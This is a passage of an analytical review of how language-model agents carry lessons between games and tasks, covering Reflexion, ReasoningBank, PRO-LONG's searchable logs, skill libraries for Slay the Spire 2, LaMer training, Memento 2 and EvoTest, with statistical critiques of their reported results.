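Reflecting on both successes and failures worked best with every model. Lippmann and colleagues conclude that reflecting on successes alone is less effective than reflecting on failures alone, but their figures show this only for GPT-4o. With the two weaker models, successes alone did slightly better. Reflection also seems to have hurt performance on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On one test of electrical conductivity, GPT-4o scored 89.7 without reflection, 75.1 with Reflexion and 67.3 with Sweet&Sour.

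ScienceWorld awards points for subgoals only when the agent makes real progress, but a mission in Avalon can succeed because an evil player is trying to win trust. If Bob plays success on mission one for this reason, Alice sees a completed subgoal. An agent built this way might record that her choice of team was sound even though Bob has fooled her.

### Rules meant to hold across tasks

Wu and Qu (2025), in *Meta-Policy Reflexion*, argue that most reflections are useful only for the task that produced them. In their method, the model examines each failed attempt and writes corrective rules in a fixed, logic-like form. The code stores the rules from all tasks together and puts the relevant ones into the prompt at each step. An optional check then compares the chosen action with constraints set by the environment or a user. If the action breaks one, the agent chooses again or falls back on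 a safe action.

Wu and Qu split ALFWorld's 134 tasks into 60 for training and 74 for testing, and ran both methods on the model Qwen3-32B. On the training tasks, the new method reached 83.9 percent after one round and 100 percent by the third, while Reflexion rose from 70.0 to 88.3 percent over five rounds. They then froze the rules and let the agent attempt each test task once. It solved 87.8 percent, or 91.4 percent with the check on actions. Reflexion reached 86.9 percent after six rounds on the test tasks themselves.

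The difference between 87.8 and 86.9 percent is less than one task in 74. The method matched Reflexion without practicing on those tasks, which counts in its favor. But Wu and Qu report no score for the model's first attempt at the test tasks with an empty store, so it's unclear how much of the 87.8 percent came from the rules. The further gain from the check may have little to do with reflection, since the check's constraints can come from outside the agent's experience. Wu and Qu note that ALFWorld's tasks resemble one another, and recommend inspecting individual tasks to see whether the gains reflect generalization.

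### Strategies from wins and losses: ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) combines lessons from successes and failures to help an agent with new tasks. The agent works through a stream of tasks and never sees the right answers. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. The same underlying model then extracts up to three lessons that explain why a success worked or how to prevent a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice.

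The code adds every lesson to the store without merging or deleting any. When a new task arrives, it finds the most similar past task by comparing embeddings and puts that task's lessons in the prompt. Before each action, the agent must indicate whether it will use them.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, the store raised success rates from 40.5 to 48.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7 to 46.3 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes reported software bugs, the two Gemini models improved by 4.6 and 3.4 points. The agents also needed fewer steps.

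A separate test on WebArena's shopping tasks measured the effect of learning from failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0 percent of the tasks with no memory, 46.5 percent with lessons from successes, and 49.7 percent with lessons from both successes and failures. A rival method that stores reusable routines fell from 44.4 to 42.2 percent when it also drew on failed attempts. An explanation of why a routine failed may still be useful even if the routine itself isn't worth copying.

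Ouyang and colleagues also claim better transfer, citing tasks that span several websites, but the evidence is thin. Scores on those tasks differ by multiples of about 3.4 points, which suggests there are only 29 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement from 10.3 to 13.8 percent corresponds to one more completed task.

### A loss may not be a mistake

Reflection teaches an agent to play better only if four conditions hold: the result shows that something went wrong, the agent finds the true cause, it states that cause at the right level of generality, and it follows the lesson later. If one of these fails, the lesson may still help by accident, but the agent has not learned from its game. If each condition held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 41 percent of lessons.

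Avalon's last step shows how luck undermines the first premise. After good completes three missions, the Assassin picks one of the three good players as Merlin. A blind guess succeeds one time in three, however well Merlin has hidden. Suppose that a careless Merlin gives enough away to raise this to two in three, and that careful and careless Merlins are equally common. Among games that good loses at this step:

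P(careless | loss) = (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/3) = 2/3

An agent that responds to every such loss with "Merlin was too obvious" is therefore wrong a third of the time. By reflecting only on losses, it also misses the careless Merlins who survive. If it reflects on successes too, it may store their reckless hints as good strategy. The advice to be more discreet might add nothing, because designers often include it in Merlin's instructions, as in *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023), another Avalon experiment.

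Faulty feedback can lower an agent's score even in tasks that involve no luck, such as programming. Shinn and colleagues' agent checked its code with tests it had written. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4 percent of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 percent. On a similar set, MBPP, 16.3 percent of passing programs were wrong. The agent submitted these wrong programs without reflecting, and its score fell from 80.1 to 77.1 percent. When the agent reflected without running any tests, on 50 hard Rust problems, its score fell from 60 to 52 percent, apparently because it could not tell when its code was already right and made harmful changes.

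ReasoningBank seems to tolerate more error. Its judge was right only 72.7 percent of the time on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges between 70 and 90 percent accurate gave similar results, although perfect labels worked best. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It may also mean that some of the benefit does not depend on a correct account of past play, since advice such as "check that the list is complete" is useful whether or not the attempt that prompted it failed.

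### Finding the cause

Even when an agent really has played badly, it must work out which decision was to blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One way to define the effect of an action a(t), compared with an alternative b, is:

effect = E[ r | s(t), a(t) ] − E[ r | s(t), b ]

Each term is the average result over the many ways the game could continue from situation s(t). The agent sees one continuation of the action it took and none of the alternative. Suppose trusting Bob lowers the good side's chance of winning from 55 to 45 percent. Detecting this from results alone would take about 400 games with each choice, at the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power.

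Reflection can work faster because the model already knows a lot about games, rooms and programs. The model uses the log to choose among explanations it could already have given. This may be why reflection on programming problems helped GPT-4 but not StarChat-beta. It also means that a diagnosis can be plausible in general but wrong about the particular game.

Mistakes are harder to trace when their symptoms appear late. In ALFWorld, an agent that fails to pick up a mug may carry on for many steps before a later action fails. The cause is then much earlier in the log than the last step, which looks like the mistake. Shinn and colleagues found that reflection eliminated almost all failures of this type, so models can sometimes trace a symptom to its source.

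Their own example of a good reflection is less convincing. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried to use one there. Afterwards it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, still took the mug first, turned on the lamp and succeeded, so the order of the search was probably never the problem. Knowing the lamp's location helped, but that is useful only if the agent returns to the same room.

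Hidden information adds another difficulty. After mission two, Alice can't tell whether Bob or Charlie played the fail card. She can correct that part of her diagnosis when she learns the roles at the end, but she still can't know what would have happened if she had accused Bob. In poker, a player who folds may never see the opponent's cards, and so has to guess at them when reflecting on whether the fold was right.

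Comparing several attempts from the same starting point is a better way to find causes. Ouyang and colleagues had the agent attempt each shopping task five times and draw lessons from the differences between attempts. The best of the five attempts succeeded on 55.1 percent of tasks, compared with 52.4 percent when the agent drew lessons from each attempt separately. A game designer could do something similar by replaying Avalon from mission two with the same roles and one changed decision. *AvalonBench* (2023), a test environment for Avalon agents, includes simple rule-based players whose behavior would add little noise. A lesson confirmed against them might still fail against players who adapt.

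### Stating the lesson at the right level

From the same loss, Alice could write "Bob is not to be trusted", "do not clear anyone after one successful mission" or "trust nobody". The first blames Bob for what his role made him do. The last would leave her unable to approve any team. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* guards against the first error by having agents use role names instead of player names. ReasoningBank's instructions similarly forbid naming specific websites. Such instructions make lessons more general, but the agent still can't tell from them how widely a lesson applies. They can also remove useful information, such as a habit Bob repeats whenever he is evil.

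An example from Lippmann and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge from a single result whether a lesson applies to other games. Their agent had to find an animal in ScienceWorld. It chose a dove egg, earned points, and concluded that an egg still counts as an animal. This is correct under ScienceWorld's scoring, but the agent wrote it as a fact about animals. In another game, an egg might count as food.

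*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that improvement on the current task is an unreliable reason to store a lesson, because many lessons that seem to help contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. It proposes trying to falsify a lesson before storing it. In Avalon, this would mean testing "trust nobody" in games where Bob is good, since those are the games where the lesson does harm. Without such tests, a false lesson can persist because the agent acts on it. An agent that never puts Bob on a team will not find out that he can be trusted. Du calls this self-reinforcing error.

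### Following the lesson later

A correct lesson also has to change what the agent does. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests this by altering the experience given to agents and checking whether their behavior changes. Agents often failed to use that experience faithfully, especially when it was condensed, as lessons are. One Othello agent stored a sound rule but kept losing. ReasoningBank requires agents to discuss each lesson before acting, which is meant to help, but an agent can say it is following a lesson and then do something else, as the mug example suggests.

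Luck can also make it hard to tell whether a lesson had any effect. Suppose Alice is a servant again in game 8 and has the right lesson in her prompt. Bob succeeds on mission one and speaks well, and she clears him despite the lesson. This time Bob is good, and her side wins. If she reflects on successes, she may now write that trusting Bob early was the key to winning. Her store will then contain two contradictory lessons from the same mistake, because this time it happened to turn out well.

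## Ways of carrying lessons into the next game

Alice's two contradictory lessons about Bob can affect game 9 only if the model receives them. Designers have developed four main methods for carrying lessons between games, which differ in how much of the old game they keep and in who decides what to drop.

| Channel | What is stored | Who writes it | How it reaches the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
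| Free-text notes | A few paragraphs of advice | The model, after a game | The code pastes them into the prompt | Little to run, but details left out of the note are lost |
| Searchable log | Every observation, action and result | The code, automatically | The model runs searches and reads what they return | Extra model calls and tokens during play |
| Skill library or typed layers | Procedures or tactical guides, each with a trigger | The model, a person or both | The code inserts entries whose trigger fits the situation | Work on triggers, checks and upkeep |
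| Training to use memory | Notes or transcripts, plus new weights | The model writes the notes, and a training algorithm changes the weights | Through the prompt of a model that has practiced using such notes | Many training games and access to the weights |

Many agents combine these methods. For example, an agent can keep a log and also write itself notes, or keep both a skill library and summaries of past games.

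### Notes pasted into the prompt

Reflexion's critiques and ReasoningBank's lessons are notes of this kind, and ReasoningBank also retrieves them by similarity. The notes take one model call to write after a game and add a few hundred tokens to the next one. But the model has to decide at the end of game 7 what will matter in game 12. If Alice's note omits that Bob volunteered for mission one, she can't recover that fact later.

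Learning from notes also requires a model that can write good ones. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, up to three attempts at each of several tasks, including Sokoban, MineSweeper and WebShop. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can trap them permanently against a wall. In MineSweeper, the player uses numbers to work out which cells are safe to uncover. WebShop is the simulated store where Reflexion had already failed to help.

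With Reflexion's notes, the share of tasks solved within three attempts went from 12.9 to 12.1 percent in Sokoban, from 8.6 to 9.8 percent in MineSweeper and from 2.3 to 3.5 percent in WebShop. The notes probably made little difference because a model that can't see how to solve a task can't explain why it failed either.

### Complete logs searched by program

The alternative is to keep the full log of every game and decide later what to look for. An earlier section asked whether Bob has ever sabotaged the first mission when he was evil, a question that a search for similar text can easily get wrong. A short program can answer it correctly by selecting the games in which Bob was evil and checking how mission one ended in each. This works only for facts that the log records in a regular form, so a simple program could not count the games in which Bob sounded nervous.

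In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a memory for coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and programs while they work. After every action, the code adds an entry to a text file, recording the action and its number, the score, the model's short statement of its plan and the resulting screen. The entries are never shortened or deleted. To use them, the model runs a text search or writes a Python script. It might, for instance, find each score change and read only what happened just before it.

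The test across games used NetHack, a dungeon game with more than 50 levels in which death is permanent. One game can take over 10,000 actions. Each agent played a "lifetime" of five games in a row, and the log carried over from each game to the next. A game's score estimates how often human players who reached the same depth with an equally experienced character went on to win.

| Model | Lifetimes per condition | Best score after five games, with log | Best score after five games, no log |
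|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

These are averages of the best score in each lifetime. After one game, when the log held nothing from earlier games, all the agents scored poorly and the log gave only a modest advantage. The advantage then grew steadily with GPT-5.6. Kimi's scores stayed low for the first few games with or without a log. Its highest score in any lifetime with a log then jumped from 12.6 to 37.9 percent in games four and five.

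A best-so-far score can only rise, so some of the increase would happen without any learning. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of scoring 20 in each game and otherwise scores 2. Its average score after one game is 5.6. Over five games it has a 67 percent chance of at least one good game, so its average best score is about 14.1. The evidence that memory helps is therefore the widening gap between agents with and without a log. Individual lifetimes also support this, since several agents with a log scored below 5 percent in their first one or two games and then reached 20 to 40 percent, while most without one stayed near the bottom.

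What the agents learned is less clear. All five games in a lifetime start from the same random seed, so an agent may have benefited from knowing one particular dungeon, such as where the first stairs are. Testing whether the log made it better at NetHack in general would require a sixth game with a different seed.

The comparison agent was also not a clean no-memory baseline. It had no log, but it could save its own notes and small programs, and the prompt at each restart included an instruction to use what it had learned from previous attempts. It is unclear whether its files survived the restarts. If they did, the experiment compared a complete log with self-written notes, which makes the log's advantage more impressive.

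Fox and colleagues also point out that their best lifetime reached 40.8 percent, while the best game on a public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.6 percent. But they picked their best from fifty games with GPT-5.6, and the leaderboard result is the best of five. Their strongest first game scored 25.7 percent with no earlier game to draw on.

A second set of tests, on ARC-AGI-3, helps explain why the log works. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover. The log covered only the current game, so the results are about how the agent reads the log, not about memory between games. An agent that could only open and read the log scored 23.1 percent, about the same as an agent with every tool but no log (24.0 percent). Text search raised the score to 27.2 percent, Python to 38.3 percent, and the ability to write files to 41.2 percent. So the agent did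 much better with both the log and computing tools than with either alone.

The agent's own notes added almost nothing when it also had a log. When the researchers deleted the agent's files after every call, its score fell from 41.2 to 40.7 percent with a log and from 24.0 to 19.9 percent without one.

The log can grow past 320,000 lines without filling the prompt, because the model reads only what its searches return. Searching still adds to the bill, and the agent's token use costs about $35 per ARC-AGI-3 game at GPT-5.5's listed price.

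### Skill libraries and typed layers

A skill library stores tactics so that an agent doesn't have to rediscover them from its log each time it needs one. Voyager introduced the idea for language-model agents in 2023 with a library of Minecraft programs. A program for making a pickaxe, for example, runs the same way every time, which suits Minecraft because its recipes don't change. Few decisions in a card game are that regular, so Cheng and colleagues store prose guides in their agent for Slay the Spire 2 and leave the model to interpret them.

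The five slots of their agent's prompt, or layers, differ in what can change their contents.

| Layer | Contents | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's role and the form of its answers | Nothing |
| 2 | Templates for the current situation and the legal moves | Nothing, though the code fills them in anew each time |
| 3 | Facts about cards, enemies and other game objects | A new version of the game |
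| 4 | Summaries of past games, filed by character, difficulty, act and type of enemy | The agent, after a game |
| 5 | Tactical guides with triggers | People, or the agent after a game |

Only the last two can hold carried-over memory, and guides written by people do not count.

The agent can add guides by studying fights in which it lost more health than it usually does against the same enemy. It writes a candidate guide and replays the decision three times with the guide in the prompt. The guide must help in at least two replays and do harm in none. Two similarity measures then compare it with existing guides, and a language model judges it. Most candidates are rejected or merged into an older guide. This process is close to the test before storing that an earlier section recommended, although three replays can catch only fairly obvious harm.

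One guide the agent learned is for a boss that removes the player's attack and skill cards from the fight on turns 2, 5, 8 and 11. The advice is to hold back important cards on those turns. It is precise, easy to check and useful in any game with that boss, whatever the seed.

Other entries fit less well. In one published prompt, the agent faces an enemy called Soul Nexus, and the retrieved advice is to win in exactly three rounds with cards such as Acrobatics and Calculated Gamble, or to defend with Afterimage. None of these cards is in the agent's deck. The prompt also includes general advice to build up poison in long fights, but the deck has no poison cards. The triggers matched the enemy and the character, but the advice came from games with other decks.

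Cheng and colleagues chose not to retrieve raw logs by similarity. They argue that two situations in this game can look alike but call for very different play, because of the order of the cards or the route taken so far. A searchable log avoids part of this problem because the model chooses what to search for, but the model must then identify which differences matter.

### Ten games per condition

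To measure what the layers contribute, the researchers ran ten games in each of five conditions at the lowest difficulty, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategic decisions. The stores were read-only during these games. A win scores 100, and a loss scores the floor reached plus about 17 points for each boss beaten.

| Condition | Guides | Summaries | Wins of 10 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | None | No | 3 | 70.4 |
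| Full prompt | None | No | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and guides | Written by people | No | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and guides | Filled in from templates | No | 6 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, guides and summaries | Written by people | Yes | 6 | 82.1 |

The agent that won three games still had the fixed layers and a restricted set of game facts, so this did not test the model on its own.

The gap between three wins and six, mentioned earlier, could easily be luck. Suppose the library made no difference, and nine of these twenty games were going to be wins anyway. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. The group without the library gets three wins or fewer in 31,060 of them and six or more in another 31,060, so about 37% of the choices produce a gap at least this large.

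P(gap of three or more) = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Even if the library were useless, a gap this large in either direction would appear by chance in more than a third of such experiments. If the true win rates were 30 and 60 percent, a study would need about 42 games in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Even the three-win gap overstates the guides' possible effect, because the basic prompt also lacks other aids, such as a running statement of the agent's strategy for the current game. With those aids but no guides, the agent won four games, two fewer than with guides. A gap of two or more would arise by chance about two times in three. Across all the games, the agent won 60 percent of the thirty with guides and 35 percent of the twenty without, a difference that could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). The consistent six wins are encouraging,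 but they don't establish that the library works.

### Harder levels and other models

Cheng and colleagues also had agents move up one difficulty level after each win and repeat the same level after each loss. Agents that could update their memory after each game got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8, while the others stopped at levels 2 to 4.

This seems to be the study's strongest evidence that experience helps, because here the agent writes its own memory, but the agents played different numbers of games and the figures give the highest level attempted, not the win rate. An agent that learned nothing and won 30 percent of its games at every level would need about 10 games on average to reach level 3 and about 23 to reach level 7, so it would tend to reach higher levels just by playing more. The result would be stronger evidence if every agent had played the same number of games.

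The researchers then gave the frozen store to two other models.

| Model | Games per condition | Wins, without and with store | Mean score, without and with store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 3 and 6 | 70.4 and 82.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5 | 0 and 0 | 14.6 and 26.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 0 and 0 | 41.3 and 33.8 |

Qwen got further with the store and DeepSeek did worse, but neither won a game. With five games in each cell, these changes could be noise. The 95 percent interval for Qwen's mean score with the store runs from 13.8 to 41.9, which just includes its score without the store. DeepSeek's interval also includes its score without the store. The prompts differed in other ways too, since the condition without the store used the basic prompt.

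It is also unclear whose experience the test transferred. Cheng and colleagues describe the store as derived from Gemini's games, but they also say that people wrote the guides used in this condition, so it seems that only the summaries could have carried Gemini's experience. The test therefore shows that we can't assume a store that may help one model will help another, but it shows very little about whether one model can learn from another's games.

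### Other agents for the same game

Six wins in ten is high compared with public results for Slay the Spire 2. In May 2026, a public benchmark listed no wins at the lowest difficulty for any of five configurations of leading models. Cheng and colleagues' agent won three games in ten without any memory store, so the game facts and the interface may account for more of its success than memory does. *AlphaDefect*, a paper from November 2026, describes the agent as a language model given extensive game knowledge.

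That paper also reports much faster progress from other approaches. Leading language models that play through general computer-use software now win up to 35 percent of games at the *highest* difficulty. The paper's own system uses a separate neural network for each character, trained only on this game, and wins 62 to 77 percent of games at that difficulty without searching ahead. The best earlier network of this type averaged 8 percent. These figures are only roughly comparable because the versions of the game differ. Still, a newer model or a different training method can clearly make a bigger difference than any yet measured for a skill library, so it is important to compare an agent that has memory only against the same model without memory.

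Each *AlphaDefect* network was trained on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions, or about 1.6 to 8.4 million games at roughly 800 decisions a game. A written guide, by contrast, can come from a single fight. A library is attractive because an agent might learn something useful from ten games, even if millions of games of training would produce a far better player.

DemoEvolve, which uses human demonstrations to improve the code around a model, falls somewhere between the two. It gained more than ten floors on held-out seeds, which is better evidence of transfer than a few wins, though reaching a higher floor doesn't necessarily mean winning more games.

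The layered prompt has a median length of about 5,000 tokens per strategic decision, excluding fixed instructions. Two public agents that append everything to one transcript sent prompts that began at around 9,000 tokens and grew to 500,000 in the worst case. Both lost all five of their games at the lowest difficulty, with the same model making the decisions. The long transcripts may not have caused their losses, because these agents differ from the layered agent in many other ways and one often submitted invalid moves.

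### Training a model to use its memory

Notes, logs and libraries don't change the model's weights, so the model must rely on its existing ability to use the text it receives. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a model to explore in one game and apply its findings in the next. After training, they froze the weights, so the model adapted only through its prompt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make a move more likely when reward followed it in the same game. A MineSweeper move that hits a mine gets no reward, however much it reveals about the board. The LaMer method trains a model on series of up to three games from the same starting position, and each series ends once the model succeeds. After a failed game, the model writes a reflection, and the next prompt includes the record of that game and the reflection.

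Let r(k,t) be the reward at step t of game k. The return within one game, counted from step t, is:

g(k,t) = r(k,t) + γ r(k,t+1) + γ² r(k,t+2) + …

LaMer adds the returns of the later games:

G(k,t) = g(k,t) + δ g(k+1,0) + δ² g(k+2,0) + …

Both γ and δ lie between 0 and 1; γ discounts later rewards within a game, and δ discounts the returns of later games. Training maximizes the average of G(0,0), the return of the entire series. With δ at 0, this is ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues normally set δ to 0.6 and gave a reward of 10 for success, so a lost first game that leads to a win in the second has a return of about 6, if we ignore γ.

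In a hypothetical example, a model chooses between two openings and can play at most two games. A cautious opening wins 40 percent of the time and reveals nothing, so a second attempt also wins 40 percent of the time. A probing opening wins 20 percent of the time, but a loss provides enough information for the model to win 90 percent of second games.

- Cautious: 4 + 0.6 × δ × 4 = 4 + 2.4δ
- Probing: 2 + 0.8 × δ × 9 = 2 + 7.2δ

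With δ at 0.6, caution has a value of 5.4 and the probe 6.3, so training favors the probe. If δ is below about 0.42, training favors caution. In practice, the best δ was around 0.6 for Sokoban and WebShop and around 0.9 for MineSweeper.

The reflections are also trained. The reward from the next game makes the model more or less likely to write that kind of reflection again, which prompting alone cannot do.

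The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the strongest ordinary method the researchers tried. Both started from Qwen3-4B and used the same number of games for each update.

| Task | Ordinary, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Ordinary, 3 attempts | Ordinary with memory, 3 attempts | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
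| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

The ordinarily trained model gained very little from extra attempts. Giving it the records and reflections from its failed games raised its score by 3.8 points in Sokoban and 5.3 in MineSweeper, but lowered it by 1.2 in WebShop. A model that is good at a task doesn't automatically make good use of memories from it. One likely reason is that ordinary training had narrowed the model's play. Across many games sampled from the same start, it repeated itself more than the LaMer model did, and an agent that keeps making the same moves benefits little from a note about why they failed.

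LaMer beats the ordinary model with memory by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points on the three tasks, which is the fairest measure of its benefit. The paper's abstract reports larger gains because it compares LaMer with a model that had no memory, and it also swaps the figures for MineSweeper and WebShop.

In two of the three tasks, LaMer did worse on the first attempt than ordinary training did. An agent that plays each game only once would therefore do worse in those tasks without benefiting from later attempts. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because each game in a series can start only after the previous one ends.

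The LaMer experiments also varied what the model carried over. With reflections alone, it solved 56.4 percent of Sokoban tasks, 80.5 percent of MineSweeper boards and 92.8 percent of WebShop tasks. These results were better than those with both reflections and full records, though in some cases only slightly. With records alone, it solved only 34.8 percent of Sokoban tasks, fewer than with ordinary training and no memory. In NetHack, by contrast, the complete record helped. The difference may be that the NetHack agents kept the record in a file and searched it, while LaMer pastes it into the prompt of a small model, which has to read it all.

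A reflection can be useful even if its reasoning is unsound. In a published MineSweeper example, the trained model recommends a cell because it touches no uncovered cell, then contradicts itself by describing the same cell as touching an uncovered 2. It also lists the coordinates of the cells to open next, which can help only on the same board.

LaMer trains a habit of exploring and adjusting into the model's weights, and this habit carries over to new tasks. In ALFWorld, models trained on four types of household task were tested on two others. LaMer solved 81.0 percent of tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1 percent for ordinary training, and 50.2 percent of those that involved placing two objects, against 36.0 percent. It also stayed ahead on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and on MineSweeper boards with more mines. The model still needed several attempts at each new task,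 so these results are evidence that it had learned how to learn from a failure, not that lessons from one task helped with another.

### What a proof of convergence covers

The NetHack and LaMer tests run at most five games in a row, and all these experiments are too short to show whether an agent would keep improving as its memory grows. *Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) approaches that question mathematically.

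In this model, the store M holds cases, each with a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. Given a new situation s, a retrieval rule μ selects a case c, and the language model p then chooses an action a:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over the cases c in M

The language model stays fixed, so all learning happens in the memory store and the retrieval rule. An empty case lets the model act on general knowledge when nothing stored is relevant.

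Retrieval starts from similarity, as in the systems described earlier, but also takes account of results. If μ₀(c) is the weight that case c gets from similarity, and Q(c) the estimated future reward from retrieving it here, then the new weight is proportional to:

μ₀(c) × exp( Q(c) / α )

A larger α makes retrieval depend more on similarity and less on past results. Suppose Alice's game 5 has a similarity weight of 0.6 and an estimated reward of 1, while game 2 has a similarity weight of 0.4 and an estimated reward of 2. With α at 1, the code would retrieve game 2 about 64 percent of the time, although it is less similar. With α at 10, it would retrieve game 2 only 42 percent of the time.

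Wang proves three main results, the simplest of which concerns a store of cases that does not change. If rewards have an upper limit and future rewards count for less than present ones, repeatedly estimating Q and updating the weights converges to the best retrieval rule for that store, where "best" takes into account a penalty for departing from retrieval by similarity. Alice may still play badly with this rule if the cases in her store are poor.

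The proof also extends to a store that changes slowly, provided that the estimates of Q adapt much faster than the store does, random errors average out to zero, and the store's contents eventually settle down. Retrieval then stays close to the best rule for the current store. In practice, an agent should have time to learn what its cases are worth before it adds many more. An agent that writes three new lessons after every game, and perhaps never retrieves most of them, adds lessons faster than it can learn their worth.

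The third result is the one that promises optimal play. It says that the difference in long-run reward between the agent and a perfect player is at most:

2 × R / (1 − γ)² × (model error + retrieval error)

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, and γ discounts future rewards as before. Model error is how far the language model's choices can be from perfect ones when it receives a nearby case. Retrieval error is the chance of failing to pick a nearby case when one exists. As the store fills up, every situation eventually has a close match. If both errors then shrink to zero, so does the difference.

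The bound is loose for ordinary values. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first factor is 200, while the long-run reward cannot exceed 10. To guarantee a result within 1 point of perfect play, the two errors together would have to be below 0.005.

The larger difficulty is that Wang assumes the language model's choices will be close to perfect when it receives *any* case from a sufficiently similar situation. Even if the case records a blunder, the model would have to recognize it and find the right move, which is much of what an agent is supposed to learn from its memory. Reflexion's failures on WebShop and the ordinary model's lower score there with memory suggest that real models often can't do this.

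A stored case can help even when the best move has changed, because the model also sees the present situation. But the model must notice how the two situations differ rather than copy the old move. That could be hard in Slay the Spire 2, where, according to Cheng and colleagues, situations that look alike can differ greatly in strategy. Relying on stored cases also assumes that the world follows fixed rules, which is not true in Avalon. If another player, Bob, also keeps a memory, the same move by Alice can have different consequences in game 20 than it had in game 5. Even if Alice's memory covered every situation she has met, it would not cover what Bob has learned since.

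## Whether experience changes play for good, and whether it transfers

Suppose Alice's side wins 8 of her first 40 games of Avalon and 20 of her next 40, a gap that luck would rarely produce. The rise could still support three different claims: that Alice reasons well within each game, that she has learned something that lasts, or that what she learned would help her at a different game.

The no-memory baseline tests the first claim. If Alice with an empty store also wins half her games against the same players, the model's own reasoning is enough to explain her results, even if her notes are sensible.

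An agent's learning is lasting only if its lead over the baseline persists, so a researcher has to look at all the later games, not just the best one, and include held-out seeds if the game's setup is random. In the NetHack lifetimes of Fox and colleagues, the lead grew, but all the play took place in one dungeon.

To test transfer, an agent must play a new game both with and without its lessons from the old one. Cheng and colleagues moved their Slay the Spire 2 memory store to other models, but those models played the same game.

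### Fifty attempts at one adventure

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, set up a test of improvement over repeated games. An agent plays the same text adventure 50 times in a row, with at most 110 commands per game, and the code restores exactly the same starting state each time. The score covers the whole session:

session score = ( R(1) + R(2) + … + R(50) ) / ( 50 × R_max )

Here R(k) is the number of points scored in game k, and R_max is the most points possible in one game. Because this score is an average, one lucky game adds little to it, but it also ignores the order of the games. An agent that scores 20, 60, 30, 70 and 20 percent has the same average as one that scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, though only the second seems to be learning. He and colleagues therefore also plot the score of every game.

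In the EvoTest agent, a second model reads the transcript after each game and rewrites the player's instructions. It also records commands that earned points and adjusts settings such as how much the player's choices vary. The next game uses either the old configuration or a new one, chosen by a rule that favors configurations that have scored well or been tried only a few times.

The table gives average session scores over six games, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player.

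| What the agent carries over | Session score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Transcripts of earlier games, as many as fit | 0.13 |
| Passages retrieved from those transcripts | 0.18 |
| A running summary | 0.25 |
| Reflexion's critiques | 0.32 |
| EvoTest's revised configuration | 0.47 |

Raw episodic records helped least here, and written interpretations of them helped more. Removing parts of EvoTest gave a similar result. On the game Detective, EvoTest's score fell from 0.94 to 0.82 without the record of past commands and to 0.52 without the rewritten instructions. Some of the gain probably came from o3, the model that did the rewriting, and not from experience alone. When Qwen3-32B played three of the games, it averaged 0.40 with o3 rewriting its configuration and 0.35 when it rewrote the configuration itself.

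About four-fifths of EvoTest's lead over Reflexion comes from two of the six games, Detective and Library. On Zork I, a famously hard game, EvoTest scored only 0.14.

The experiment also shows how an agent can lose its gains. A version that chose configurations greedily scored 0.68 on Detective, because it sometimes committed to a change that had scored well once by luck. The full agent could go back to an older configuration with a better average score.

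This is good evidence of learning that lasts for a session, because the agent with no memory played the same 50 games and did not improve. It doesn't show that the agent became better at adventures in general. He and colleagues acknowledge that a lesson about unlocking a door may fail if the key is in a different room, but they did not test the agent with the key moved.

### Scoring moves instead of results

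EvoTest's agent did much worse in the study by Guo and colleagues, which used Four in a Row, Othello on a 6×6 board, and CircleCat. Most players won almost no games because the opponents were hard to beat, so win rates would have shown very little. Guo and colleagues instead compared each move with the greedy one, the obvious move that attracts beginners.

Both of their measures need a value V for every legal move. In Four in a Row, this comes from a program that solves the game. In Othello, it comes from a search five moves deep. In CircleCat, where the player adds one wall per turn and the cat then takes one step, the value of a wall is:

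V = 3 × (steps added to the cat's shortest escape) + 1.5 × (exits removed) + 0.05 × (cells cut off)

A wall that seals the cat in completely earns 20 more.

The first measure, Greedy Value Difference, shows how much a player gains over the greedy move. It converts the values of all the legal moves into shares that add up to 1:

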